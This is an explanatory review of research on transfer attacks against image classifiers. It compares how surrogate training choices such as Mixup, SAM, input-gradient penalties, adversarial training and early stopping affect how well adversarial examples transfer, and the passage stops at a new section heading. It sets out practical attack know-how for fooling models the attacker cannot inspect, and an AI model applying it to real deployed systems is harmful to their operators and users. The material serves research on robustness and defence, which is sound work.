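# Combining surrogate training choices to increase the transfer of adversarial examples: what systematic benchmarks show

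## Transfer attacks and the surrogate training choices under test

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A person sees little or no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a fairly large share of the examples built against one neural network also fooled other networks, even those that had a different number of layers or were trained on a separate set of images.

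In a transfer attack, the attacker wants to fool an image classifier, the target model, but cannot see its weights or compute its gradients. They instead build the adversarial example on their own model, the surrogate model, and submit it to the target unchanged. (Many papers write "victim" for the target and "substitute" for the surrogate.) The attacker can send images to the target and train a copy on its outputs, or train a network on their own data. In the second case, according to the overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the attacker "relies somewhat on luck". The benchmarks of surrogate training concern this second case and are meant to show how far better training choices can reduce that reliance on luck.

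### One image, from surrogate to target

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the procedure with a picture of a walking stick, which is an insect in the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The surrogate is Inception-v3, a convolutional network. The picture has 299 × 299 pixels and three colour channels, so it consists of 268,203 numbers between 0 and 255.

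The attacker runs the picture through Inception-v3 and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to "walking stick". Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, then gives the derivative of this loss with respect to each of the picture's 268,203 colour values. The attacker uses only the sign of each derivative, raising the colour value by one where it is positive and lowering it by one where it is negative. They recompute the gradient on the altered picture and repeat the step, just under twenty times in total, keeping every value within 15 of its original. They then give the final picture to other networks, such as Inception-v4 or ResNet-152, whose gradients they have never seen.

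In this plain form, the attack rarely transfers. On 5,000 images, it fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, in 99.9% of cases, but Inception-v4 in only 14.8% and ResNet-152 in only 8.9%. The walking-stick picture that fooled every network in the illustration came from a variant that adds random resizing.

A linear model is the clearest illustration of why such small changes suffice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. Each change is too small to see, but their combined effect on the output grows with the number of inputs, which is very large for an image.

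### The update rules

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label, $L$ for the surrogate's loss and $\epsilon$ for the most that any colour value may change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, to $x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, is the procedure in the walking-stick case. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced it as the "basic iterative method", and some papers still write BIM:

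$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\},\qquad x_0=x$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for worst-case perturbations. PGD has the same update but starts from a random point within $\epsilon$ of $x$ instead of from $x$ itself.

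Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum,

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\rVert_1},$$

and steps along $\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) tried values of $\mu$ from 0 to 2. Success against unseen networks peaked near $\mu=1$, where the sum gives all past gradients equal weight.

Input diversity (DI) keeps the attack's update step but computes the gradient on a transformed image, $\nabla_x L(T(x_t),y)$, where $T$ randomly resizes and pads the image with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Xie and colleagues set $p=0.5$, enlarged the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 and padded it to 330. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) describes DI as shrinking the image to a fraction of its side length and padding it back to the original size. Both versions are called DI, so two papers that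 report results "with DI" may have run different attacks.

### Budgets and scores

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 on its 0–255 scale, and a paper that writes $\epsilon=16$ usually means 16/255. The attack also depends on the number and size of its steps. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255, so a colour value reaches the limit only if all ten steps go the same way. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a hundred steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255, so a colour value can change direction many times and still reach the limit.

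An untargeted attack succeeds when the target gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ beforehand and changes the image to reduce the loss for that label. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the one-step form as $x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,t))$. Targeted attacks are harder, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for them instead of ten.

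The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. Target accuracy under attack is the share that the target still classifies correctly, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. For an untargeted attack on a fixed set of images, the two add up to 100%. But a success rate is only reasonable if the target classified the clean images correctly, and the images that qualify can change with every new target. Li and colleagues report accuracy for that reason, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also uses it. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition of a successful transfer, in which the surrogate and the target must both label the clean image correctly and misclassify the perturbed one.

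### The training choices

All of this happens after training, but the attacker makes the choices below while training the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues compared the first nine, and the last column gives their ranges for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) studied early stopping, weight averaging, and SAM and several of its variants. In the formulas, $f(x)$ stands for the logits (the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities), $\ell$ for the loss on one image, $L$ for the average training loss, $\theta$ for the weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of a penalty.

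| Choice | What it does in training | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels: $bx_i+(1-b)x_j$, $by_i+(1-b)y_j$, with $b$ random | 10% to 90% of samples |
| CutMix | Pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels | 10% to 90% of samples |
| Cutout | Blanks out a random region smaller than $M\times M$ pixels | $M$ = 8 to 24 |
| Label smoothing | Gives the true class probability $1-p$ and spreads $p$ evenly over the others | $p$ = 0.1 to 0.5 |
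| Adversarial training | Minimizes $\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)$, the loss on the worst nearby image | $\epsilon$ = 0.01 to 1 |
| IR (input gradient penalty) | Adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert$ to the loss | $\lambda$ = 0.1 to 1 |
| JR (input Jacobian penalty) | Adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert_F$ to the loss | $\lambda$ = 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| ER (weight-gradient penalty) | Adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert^2$ to the loss | $\lambda$ = 0.001 to 0.1 |
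| SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) | Minimizes $\max_{\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert\le\rho}L(\hat\theta)$, the worst loss within radius $\rho$ of the weights | $\rho$ = 0.01 to 0.2 |
| SWA (weight averaging) | Averages the weights from the last epochs | – |
| Early stopping | Keeps the weights from an epoch before the end of training | – |
| Weight decay | Adds $\lambda\theta$ to each gradient, which pulls the weights towards zero | – |

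In adversarial training, $\epsilon$ is the budget for the perturbations used to train the surrogate, and it is separate from the budget of the later attack. Zhang and colleagues measure the two differently, limiting the perturbation's total length (its Euclidean norm) in training and the change to each colour value in the attack. Adversarial training began as a defence, but an attacker who wants a good surrogate uses a much smaller training budget than a defender would. The literature calls this slight adversarial training or "little robustness".

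SAM approximates the worst neighbour by taking one step of length $\rho$ uphill from the current weights. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This adds one forward and backward pass per iteration.

The methods in the first five rows change the training data. Cutout and adversarial training change only the image, label smoothing changes only the label, and Mixup and CutMix change both. IR, JR and ER add a term to the loss. SAM changes which loss the optimizer minimizes, while SWA and early stopping mainly determine which weights the attacker uses. Another method, LGV, fine-tunes a trained surrogate at a high learning rate and attacks the models collected along the way.

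These choices partly overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training of logistic regression is close to a form of weight decay that penalizes the absolute size of the weights. Unlike ordinary weight decay, the adversarial penalty can fade once the model makes confident predictions. Adding a second training choice may therefore repeat part of the first one's effect.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

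Two properties of the surrogate recur in explanations of transfer. Zhang and colleagues define smoothness through the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, the matrix of second derivatives that records how the gradient changes as the image moves. They take its largest eigenvalue and average it over the data. The scale runs backwards: a small number means a smooth model. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients at the same image,

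$$S=\frac{\nabla_x\ell_F\cdot\nabla_x\ell_G}{\lVert\nabla_x\ell_F\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell_G\rVert},$$

with $F$ the surrogate and $G$ the target.

Gradient similarity and surrogate smoothness should both affect transfer. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by roughly $\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell_G$, but the attacker does not know $\nabla_x\ell_G$ and has to use the surrogate's gradient instead. The closer the two gradients are in direction, the more each step raises the target's loss. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141, an angle of about 82 degrees, between the gradients of an ordinary ResNet18 surrogate and an ordinary VGG16 target on CIFAR-10. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 × 3) would typically have a cosine of around 0.02 in size, so the two models' gradients are related, but better alignment could still help an attacker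 a lot. Smoothness matters because the attack moves away from the original image. If the surrogate's gradient changes direction sharply after a few steps, the later steps follow features of the loss that are specific to that network. On a smooth surrogate, any initial alignment persists further from the image. Smoothness should therefore matter more at large perturbation budgets than at small ones, where the gradient has little room to turn.

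Attackers can measure the smoothness of their own surrogate, but not its similarity to a target they have never seen. Zhang and colleagues therefore train many surrogates of one architecture in different ways and measure how well each aligns with all the others. They assume that a surrogate that aligns with surrogates trained in most other ways will also align with an unknown target.

Smoothness is also different from sharpness, which *Going Further* uses in its explanations. Sharpness describes how fast the loss rises when the weights change, while smoothness, as defined here, concerns changes to the image. SAM and ER act on the weights, while IR and JR act on the input. Some of the effect of SAM and ER carries over to the input, but how much has to be measured.

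Zhang and colleagues combine these quantities in a lower bound, adapted from earlier work, on the probability that an adversarial example transfers. The bound rises as the attack fools the surrogate more reliably, as both models make fewer mistakes on clean images, as their gradients align better, and as the surrogate becomes smoother. It uses the worst alignment and the worst curvature anywhere in the data, whereas the experiments measure averages. The bound gives a reason to examine these factors, but it is little help in predicting the success rate or which factor matters more.

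### What makes a benchmark systematic

A paper that proposes a single technique usually compares it with a baseline under conditions chosen for that paper. If one paper tests Mixup on a ResNet18 and another tests SAM on a ResNet50 against different targets, the results don't show which choice is better or how well the two work together. Li and colleagues found the same problem in how attacks are evaluated. Papers tested few models, and many added their method only to plain I-FGSM, so it is unclear whether the method would still help alongside stronger techniques. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, ten networks serve in turn as surrogate and target, on 5,000 images that all the targets classify correctly, and the researchers search through combinations of attack components.

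Zhang and colleagues do something comparable for training, using one surrogate architecture per dataset, ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They run the same PGD attack on every surrogate, at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and test the resulting examples on the same four targets. They also cap the strength of the gradient penalties and SAM to keep the surrogates above 90% accuracy on clean images; otherwise a penalty could do badly simply because it had made the surrogate a poor classifier. *Going Further* uses a similar design, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten targets per dataset.

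Both studies repeat their training runs, and Zhang and colleagues use three per setting. In one of their ImageNette comparisons, the surrogate trained with IR reached an average success rate of 62.5%, with an error bar of 14.3 points. Training each surrogate only once could easily rank two recipes in the wrong order.

The last requirement is to test combinations as well as single choices, since the effect of one choice can depend on another. In an example from outside training, *The Scissors Effect* finds that resizing the input, which researchers had treated as broadly helpful, hurts transfer when the surrogate is adversarially robust. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with SAM and an input penalty together for this reason. The large 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares attacks within each category, by default on a single ResNet-50 surrogate, and does not test combinations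 across categories.

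## Training recipes compared one at a time in a common experiment

Zhang and colleagues published the widest side-by-side comparison of training recipes at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet18 surrogates from scratch for 200 epochs and attacked ResNet50, VGG16, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. On ImageNette, they started with a ResNet50 pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, fine-tuned it for 50 epochs with each recipe, and attacked VGG16, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and Xception. All eight targets are convolutional networks.

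They trained surrogates with most recipes at five strengths and with adversarial training at seven budgets. The table gives, in percent, the surrogates' accuracy on clean test images and the success rates of untargeted PGD attacks at a budget of 4/255 against one target model per dataset.

| Recipe | CIFAR-10, success on ResNet50 | ImageNette, success on DenseNet121 | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | ImageNette, clean accuracy |
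|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 54.3 | 17.5 | 94.4 | 96.7 |
| Mixup, weakest | 34.7 | 12.7 | 95.0 | 97.1 |
| Mixup, strongest | 18.5 | 6.7 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| CutMix, weakest | 29.3 | 10.6 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| CutMix, strongest | 13.5 | 6.3 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| Cutout, weakest | 51.5 | 16.7 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Cutout, strongest | 37.7 | 14.3 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 33.4 | 8.7 | 94.8 | 97.5 |
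| Label smoothing, strongest | 32.8 | 7.1 | 94.4 | 98.0 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0 | 20.5 | 94.3 | 96.0 |
| IR (input gradient penalty) | 62.3 | 31.7 | 92.8 | 96.1 |
| JR (input Jacobian penalty) | 74.2 | 37.3 | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| ER (weight-gradient penalty) | 64.9 | 20.9 | 92.8 | 97.1 |
| SAM | 76.1 | 29.7 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

For each of the last five recipes, the table shows only one setting from the range tested, so a recipe that does poorly here might do better at another strength.

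### Augmentations that change the labels

Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing all made the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer less well. Each recipe did worse than standard training in all 48 comparisons, which covered two datasets, four targets per dataset, three attack budgets, and both untargeted and targeted attacks. This was true at each recipe's weakest setting as well as its strongest. The weakest Mixup setting blends only a tenth of the training samples, but it still lowered the transfer success rate by 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

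Zhang and colleagues explain this by gradient similarity. A surrogate trained on altered data fits a different distribution from the target's, so its gradients should point in different directions. Consistent with this, the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG16 target on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.141 with standard training to 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with Mixup. Cutout, which leaves the label unchanged, lowered it only to 0.103 and also reduced transfer the least. At its weakest setting, Cutout transferred about as well as standard training, and at large attack budgets it sometimes did slightly better.

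Label smoothing made the surrogates steadily smoother on both datasets, which by itself should help transfer, but the success rate still fell. Smoothness is therefore not enough if the surrogate's gradients are poorly aligned with the target model's.

The size of the label-smoothing effect depends on the attack, however. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that includes one that uses no gradients. With PGD at 4/255, the weakest label smoothing reduced success against VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from 42.3% to 28.6%. With AutoAttack, the standard surrogate's success fell to 30.1%, while the label-smoothed surrogate reached 28.2%, a difference well within the error bars. Mixup and CutMix still clearly reduced transfer under AutoAttack, as did label smoothing on ImageNette.

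Surrogates in the table that classified new images more accurately also did not always produce adversarial examples that worked better on new models. The strongest Mixup and CutMix settings gave two of the three most accurate CIFAR-10 surrogates and the two lowest success rates.

This may matter for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They usually need heavy augmentation to train well, and earlier work had found that they make poor surrogates. Zhang and colleagues compared two public versions of the same transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet. One was pre-trained at large scale, then fine-tuned with Mixup and other augmentations. The other was trained from scratch with SAM. The SAM version was less accurate (80.2% versus 84.5%), but its success rate was 11 to 32 points higher against all six convolutional targets. The two versions differ in pre-training,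 augmentation and optimizer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from leaving out the augmentation.

### Adversarial training at small and large budgets

Adversarial training also changes the images. As the training budget grew from zero, the transfer success rate rose to a peak and then fell. The best training budget differed between the datasets and depended on the budget of the later attack.

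To explain the rise, Zhang and colleagues split the adversarial loss into the ordinary loss and a remainder:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)=\ell(f(x),y)+\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\ell(f(x),y)\Big]$$

If the training image is at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, so the remainder comes mostly from the curvature and is about $\tfrac12\sigma\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian and $\epsilon$ is the training budget. Training that shrinks the remainder also shrinks $\sigma$, which makes the surrogate smoother. The penalty on $\sigma$ grows with the square of $\epsilon$.

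As the budget grew, the measured curvature fell steeply at first and then levelled off, because little was left to remove. Gradient similarity declined slowly but steadily. A small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of gradient similarity, while increasing the budget further mostly reduces similarity. The researchers suspect that similarity falls because many adversarial images lie away from the region that natural images occupy, and a larger budget allows more such images. Their only support for this explanation is indirect and comes from the augmentation results.

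Even at small attack budgets, the gain from adversarially training the surrogate is uneven. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate succeeded more often than those from the standard one against VGG16 (50.3% vs. 42.3%), about as often against InceptionV3, and less often against DenseNet121 (65.3% vs. 70.7%). On ImageNette, the gain was modest at 4/255 and much larger at 16/255, where success against MobileNetV2 rose from 49.3% to 97.5%.

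Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that untargeted attacks at 16/255 may succeed just by distorting the image, which would fool many models whether or not they share a weakness. Distortion alone is much less likely to make a model predict the specific label an attacker chose. In the targeted version of the MobileNetV2 test, success rose from 19.5% to 88.3%, so most of the ImageNette gain looks real.

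Two more recent studies found that adversarially trained surrogates can produce more transferable examples than standard ones. *Defense That Attacks* tested four small surrogate architectures against eight larger standard targets on the full ImageNet collection, with an attack budget of 16/255. The targets' average accuracy was 32.88% on examples from standard surrogates and 26.58% on examples from surrogates adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found that ResNets trained with a very small budget, a Euclidean length of 0.01, were much better than ordinary surrogates for targeted attacks.

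Two other studies found that attacks transferred much less well to ordinary targets from defended surrogates than from ordinary ones. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks with surrogates that included models from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to resist adversarial examples. Against ordinary targets, ordinary surrogates reduced accuracy by 49 points more than the best defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, and by 25 points more on ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (2024) reported that ordinary surrogates had an average advantage of 35 points against an ordinary ResNet50.

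The training budgets probably explain most of this disagreement. RobustBench tests its models at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Changing every colour value by that much gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 6.1 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Zhang and colleagues only went up to training budgets of 1 and 5, and success was already falling before those limits. A model built to withstand RobustBench's tests is therefore likely to be well past the peak. This fits Fenaux and colleagues' finding of little difference between their weakest and strongest defended surrogates.

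By the same conversion, the 2/255 training budget in *Defense That Attacks* is a length of about 3, which is not especially small. Its surrogates had also lost much of their clean accuracy, classifying only 59% to 65% of the original images correctly. They still beat the standard surrogates, perhaps because the attack budget was four times the one that Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet, and smoothness helps more when the attack budget is larger. But a milder recipe might have gained more than their 6 points. *Defense That Attacks* tested only one training budget, so it can't show which budget works best, and its general conclusion that adversarially trained models are better attackers goes too far for standard targets.

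Two further results support the idea that strong adversarial training makes a model's gradients point in different directions from those of ordinary models. Wang and colleagues found that transfer can be weak between two networks of the same architecture if only one is adversarially robust. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which studied attacks on many surrogates at once, found that removing all the normally trained surrogates barely affected transfer to adversarially trained targets, and that removing the adversarially trained surrogates barely affected transfer to normally trained targets. Removing one architecture family, however, usually hurt transfer to the other family. A model's weaknesses seem to depend more on how it was trained than on its architecture.

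### SAM and the input penalties trade places

The remaining recipes do not change the training data. IR and JR are meant to make the surrogate smoother directly. Penalizing the Hessian would take too much computation, so both penalize first derivatives instead. Zhang and colleagues justify this for IR with an approximation in which the squared norm of the loss gradient roughly bounds the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. JR penalizes the derivatives of the logits, because the loss hardly changes with the input if the logits hardly change.

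The smoothing effect of SAM and ER carried over from the weights to the input, as earlier theory suggested, but only weakly. IR and JR produced much smoother surrogates, especially on CIFAR-10. If smoothness alone determined transfer, adversarial examples from IR and JR surrogates would have transferred best on both datasets.

The next table follows these recipes across the three attack budgets, against the same two targets as before and again in per cent.

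| Recipe | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 54.3 | 79.9 | 92.8 | 17.5 | 42.7 | 81.4 |
| IR | 62.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 31.7 | 85.6 | 99.5 |
| JR | 74.2 | 94.1 | 98.3 | 37.3 | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| ER | 64.9 | 94.2 | 99.6 | 20.9 | 51.1 | 89.3 |
| SAM | 76.1 | 97.5 | 99.8 | 29.7 | 72.8 | 97.1 |

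On CIFAR-10, SAM beat IR in all twelve targeted comparisons and nearly all the untargeted ones. It beat JR in eleven of twelve untargeted comparisons but only seven of twelve targeted ones. The order reversed on ImageNette, where SAM lost to JR in all 24 comparisons and to IR in 21 of 24.

JR's lead on ImageNette is better supported than SAM's lead on CIFAR-10. SAM's lead is often small. In the table, SAM reached 76.1% and JR 74.2%, with error bars of 1.5 and 2.0 points. Many of JR's leads on ImageNette are far larger. Against MobileNetV2 at 8/255, JR reached 67.6% and SAM 42.3%, with error bars of 3.6 and 1.1 points. IR also did well there, at 65.2%, but its error bar was 16.4 points, so a single IR surrogate could turn out much better or worse than the average. The AutoAttack runs generally gave the same order as these results on each dataset.

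Gradient similarity helps to explain why SAM does so well on CIFAR-10 even though its surrogate is less smooth. SAM raised the cosine similarity with the ordinary VGG16 target by 0.055 and JR raised it by 0.044, while IR barely changed it. In a comparison of the recipes on a single architecture, SAM was also the only one whose gradients aligned with those of every other recipe better than standard training's did. The researchers speculate that SAM finds a solution that represents a set of nearby models, so attacking it is a little like attacking an ensemble.

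The CIFAR-10 results against DenseNet121 at 4/255 fit this account well. The two recipes that clearly raised gradient similarity also raised the success rate, from 70.7% with standard training to 84.1% with JR and 88.5% with SAM. IR, ER and adversarial training barely changed the similarity, and all had lower success rates than standard training, between 62.8% and 65.3%. IR did relatively better at larger budgets. Against ResNet50, its success rate was 12 points below JR's at 4/255 but 2 points above it at 8/255, as one would expect if smoothness helps mainly when the attack moves further from the original image.

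It is less clear why the order reverses on ImageNette, because the image size, the surrogate architecture, the target models and the use of pre-training all changed together. Image size might favour the smoother surrogates. For the same limit per colour value, a perturbation of a 224-pixel image can be seven times as long as that of a 32-pixel image, so the surrogate's gradient has more distance over which to turn. However, if this were the main reason, smoothness should be more closely related to success on ImageNette than on CIFAR-10, and it was not.

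The settings may explain part of the reversal. The reported SAM surrogates used a radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the middle of the five radii tested, but 0.2 on ImageNette, the smallest of five that went up to 3. ER, the least effective penalty on ImageNette, also ran at the lowest of its five strengths there. A stronger SAM setting might have narrowed the gap, so the ImageNette result is weak evidence against SAM itself. It does show that an attacker cannot assume the best recipe on one dataset will also be the best on another.

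### How much smoothness and similarity explain

Zhang and colleagues then tested the two explanations across their surrogates. For each target and attack budget, they correlated the success rate with the surrogate's smoothness, its gradient similarity to that target, its clean accuracy, and how reliably the attack fooled the surrogate itself. They also fitted linear regressions, which predict the success rate from a weighted sum of these four properties. A regression's $R^2$ is the share of the variance in success rate that it explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

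| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success with gradient similarity | 0.59 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Correlation of success with smoothness | 0.42 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Correlation of success with clean accuracy | −0.26 to 0.29 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| $R^2$ from smoothness and similarity | 0.77 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| $R^2$ from all four properties | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

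Smoothness and similarity together explain between 69% and 92% of the variance, and adding the other two properties improves the fit by at most five points. On CIFAR-10, their relative importance changes with the attack budget. Against DenseNet121, the correlation with similarity fell from 0.88 at 4/255 to 0.59 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70. Similarity should therefore be the priority in a surrogate for small perturbations, while a surrogate for large ones needs more smoothness. On ImageNette the shift was weaker, and similarity remained the better predictor at every budget.

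The regression is good evidence that smoothness and similarity capture most of what distinguishes these surrogates, but weaker evidence about what causes transfer. Each recipe changes many things about a network at once, so the two measures could partly be proxies for something nobody measured. The regression also has fewer independent cases than models, because some surrogates are variants of the same recipe. Five strengths of CutMix, for example, resemble each other more than they resemble SAM. Finally, the researchers fitted the regression to the same surrogates it explains and did not use it to predict the success of a new recipe.

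An attacker also can't use the regression to forecast success, despite its high $R^2$, because it requires the surrogate's similarity to the actual target, which an attacker in this setting cannot measure. Some relationship between this similarity and success is almost guaranteed, because the attack follows the surrogate's gradient. It is less obvious that similarity measured at the clean image would still predict so much after the attack has moved away from that image.

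The low correlation between transfer and clean accuracy was also measured only on accurate surrogates. The researchers deliberately kept accuracy high, and the surrogates in the first table all score between about 93% and 98%, a range too narrow for accuracy to explain much. The result is a reason not to give up transfer for another point of accuracy, but a surrogate that misclassifies a third of the clean images could still be a bad choice because of those errors.

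The contrasts between recipes are in some ways better evidence than the regression, because they separate smoothness from similarity more clearly than a correlation across all the surrogates does. Label smoothing increased smoothness but reduced similarity and transfer. On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained with SAM were less smooth than those trained with IR, but they had higher similarity and transferred better.

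*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) comes closer to testing causation because it deliberately changed how the target was trained, taking the defender's side. It used the same measures of smoothness and similarity. Lowering the learning rate made the target less smooth and its gradients less similar to the surrogate's. Transfer fell as expected, with the target's robustness to transfer attacks improving by up to 64%. But the learning rate changed smoothness and similarity together, so the experiment can't be used to separate their effects, and changing the surrogate may not have the same effect as changing the target.

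## Stopping time, optimizer and sharpness-aware training compared

Zhang and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 surrogate for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), but an attacker can stop much earlier. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained surrogates of five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, saved the weights after every epoch, and used many of the saved versions to attack the same targets.

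The best surrogate came from partway through training. In a momentum attack with a ResNet18 surrogate and a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), a GoogLeNet target had 26.6% accuracy when the attack used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the one most people would keep. With the best intermediate checkpoint, its accuracy dropped to 5.6%, and the other four targets dropped to 2–3% instead of 16–19%. On ImageNet, the gains were usually smaller. Undertraining a ResNet18 surrogate lowered a DenseNet121 target's accuracy only from 15.1% to 12.6%, and undertraining a MobileNetV2 surrogate barely helped.

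Miller and Vosoughi picked the best epoch after seeing the results, which slightly overstates the benefit of undertraining. But for nearly every attack, the same epoch was best against all the targets, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models of their own.

The measurements also fit the explanation based on gradient similarity and smoothness. The surrogate's gradient similarity to the targets and its transfer both rose sharply after epoch 30, and in many cases the similarity hardly fell afterwards. The curvature of the loss around the images reached a low point at the best epoch and then rose. Training past that epoch therefore seems to reduce the surrogate's smoothness more than its gradient similarity. MobileNetV2 was the only architecture without such a low point, and it benefited least from stopping early.

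### The peak after the learning rate drops

Epoch 30 was also when Miller and Vosoughi first cut the learning rate, the size of the optimizer's steps, to a tenth of its starting value. They repeated the ResNet18 experiment with other batch sizes and starting rates, and transfer still peaked within about five epochs of a cut. When the learning rate went up and down in cycles, transfer did too. The effect was weaker with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

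Gubri and colleagues studied this link directly by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimizer, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 50 and 100. They used the model from each epoch as a surrogate to attack ten target models, running I-FGSM for 50 steps with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Success against every target peaked between epochs 51 and 55. On ImageNet, with cuts at epochs 30 and 60, success against the eight convolutional targets peaked at most seven epochs after one of the cuts. Success against the two vision transformers stayed low and level after the second cut.

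To check that the learning-rate cut mattered, the researchers trained five more surrogates with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked after the cut each time, though the peak was weaker for the cut at epoch 25, when the network was still learning rapidly. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking. The cut therefore causes the peak, and transfer depends much more on the time since the last cut than on the number of epochs.

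Sharpness in the weights fell abruptly at the same moments, after each cut, then rose slowly as transfer declined. The drop appeared in both of the researchers' measures: the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, which gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the Hessian's trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions.

They picture the loss as a valley. At a high learning rate, each step overshoots the valley floor and lands on the opposite slope. Smaller steps let the network descend to the floor, where its adversarial examples transfer best, but with more training it settles into a narrow hole specific to that network. To support this, they estimated whether every fourth training step went past the lowest point in its direction, and found more overshooting in the five epochs before a learning-rate cut than in the five after it.

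The moved cuts are weaker evidence that sharpness causes the peak, because a cut also changes the loss and everything else about the network. Clean accuracy cannot explain the later decline, since it kept rising while transfer fell.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, attribute the decline to overfitting. They averaged the gradients of many saved versions of a single surrogate instead of choosing one epoch, and favoured versions with a small gap between training and validation accuracy. Adding the roughly 40 most overfitted of 100 versions lowered the success rate. On ImageNet at 16/255, attacks on the selected versions of one ResNet-18 fooled four convolutional targets 89.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for an ensemble of four different, fully trained networks. Part of that gain may come from attacking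 so many versions at once. The accuracy gap is still a convenient stopping rule, because an attacker can measure it without any other models.

### Do networks learn robust features first?

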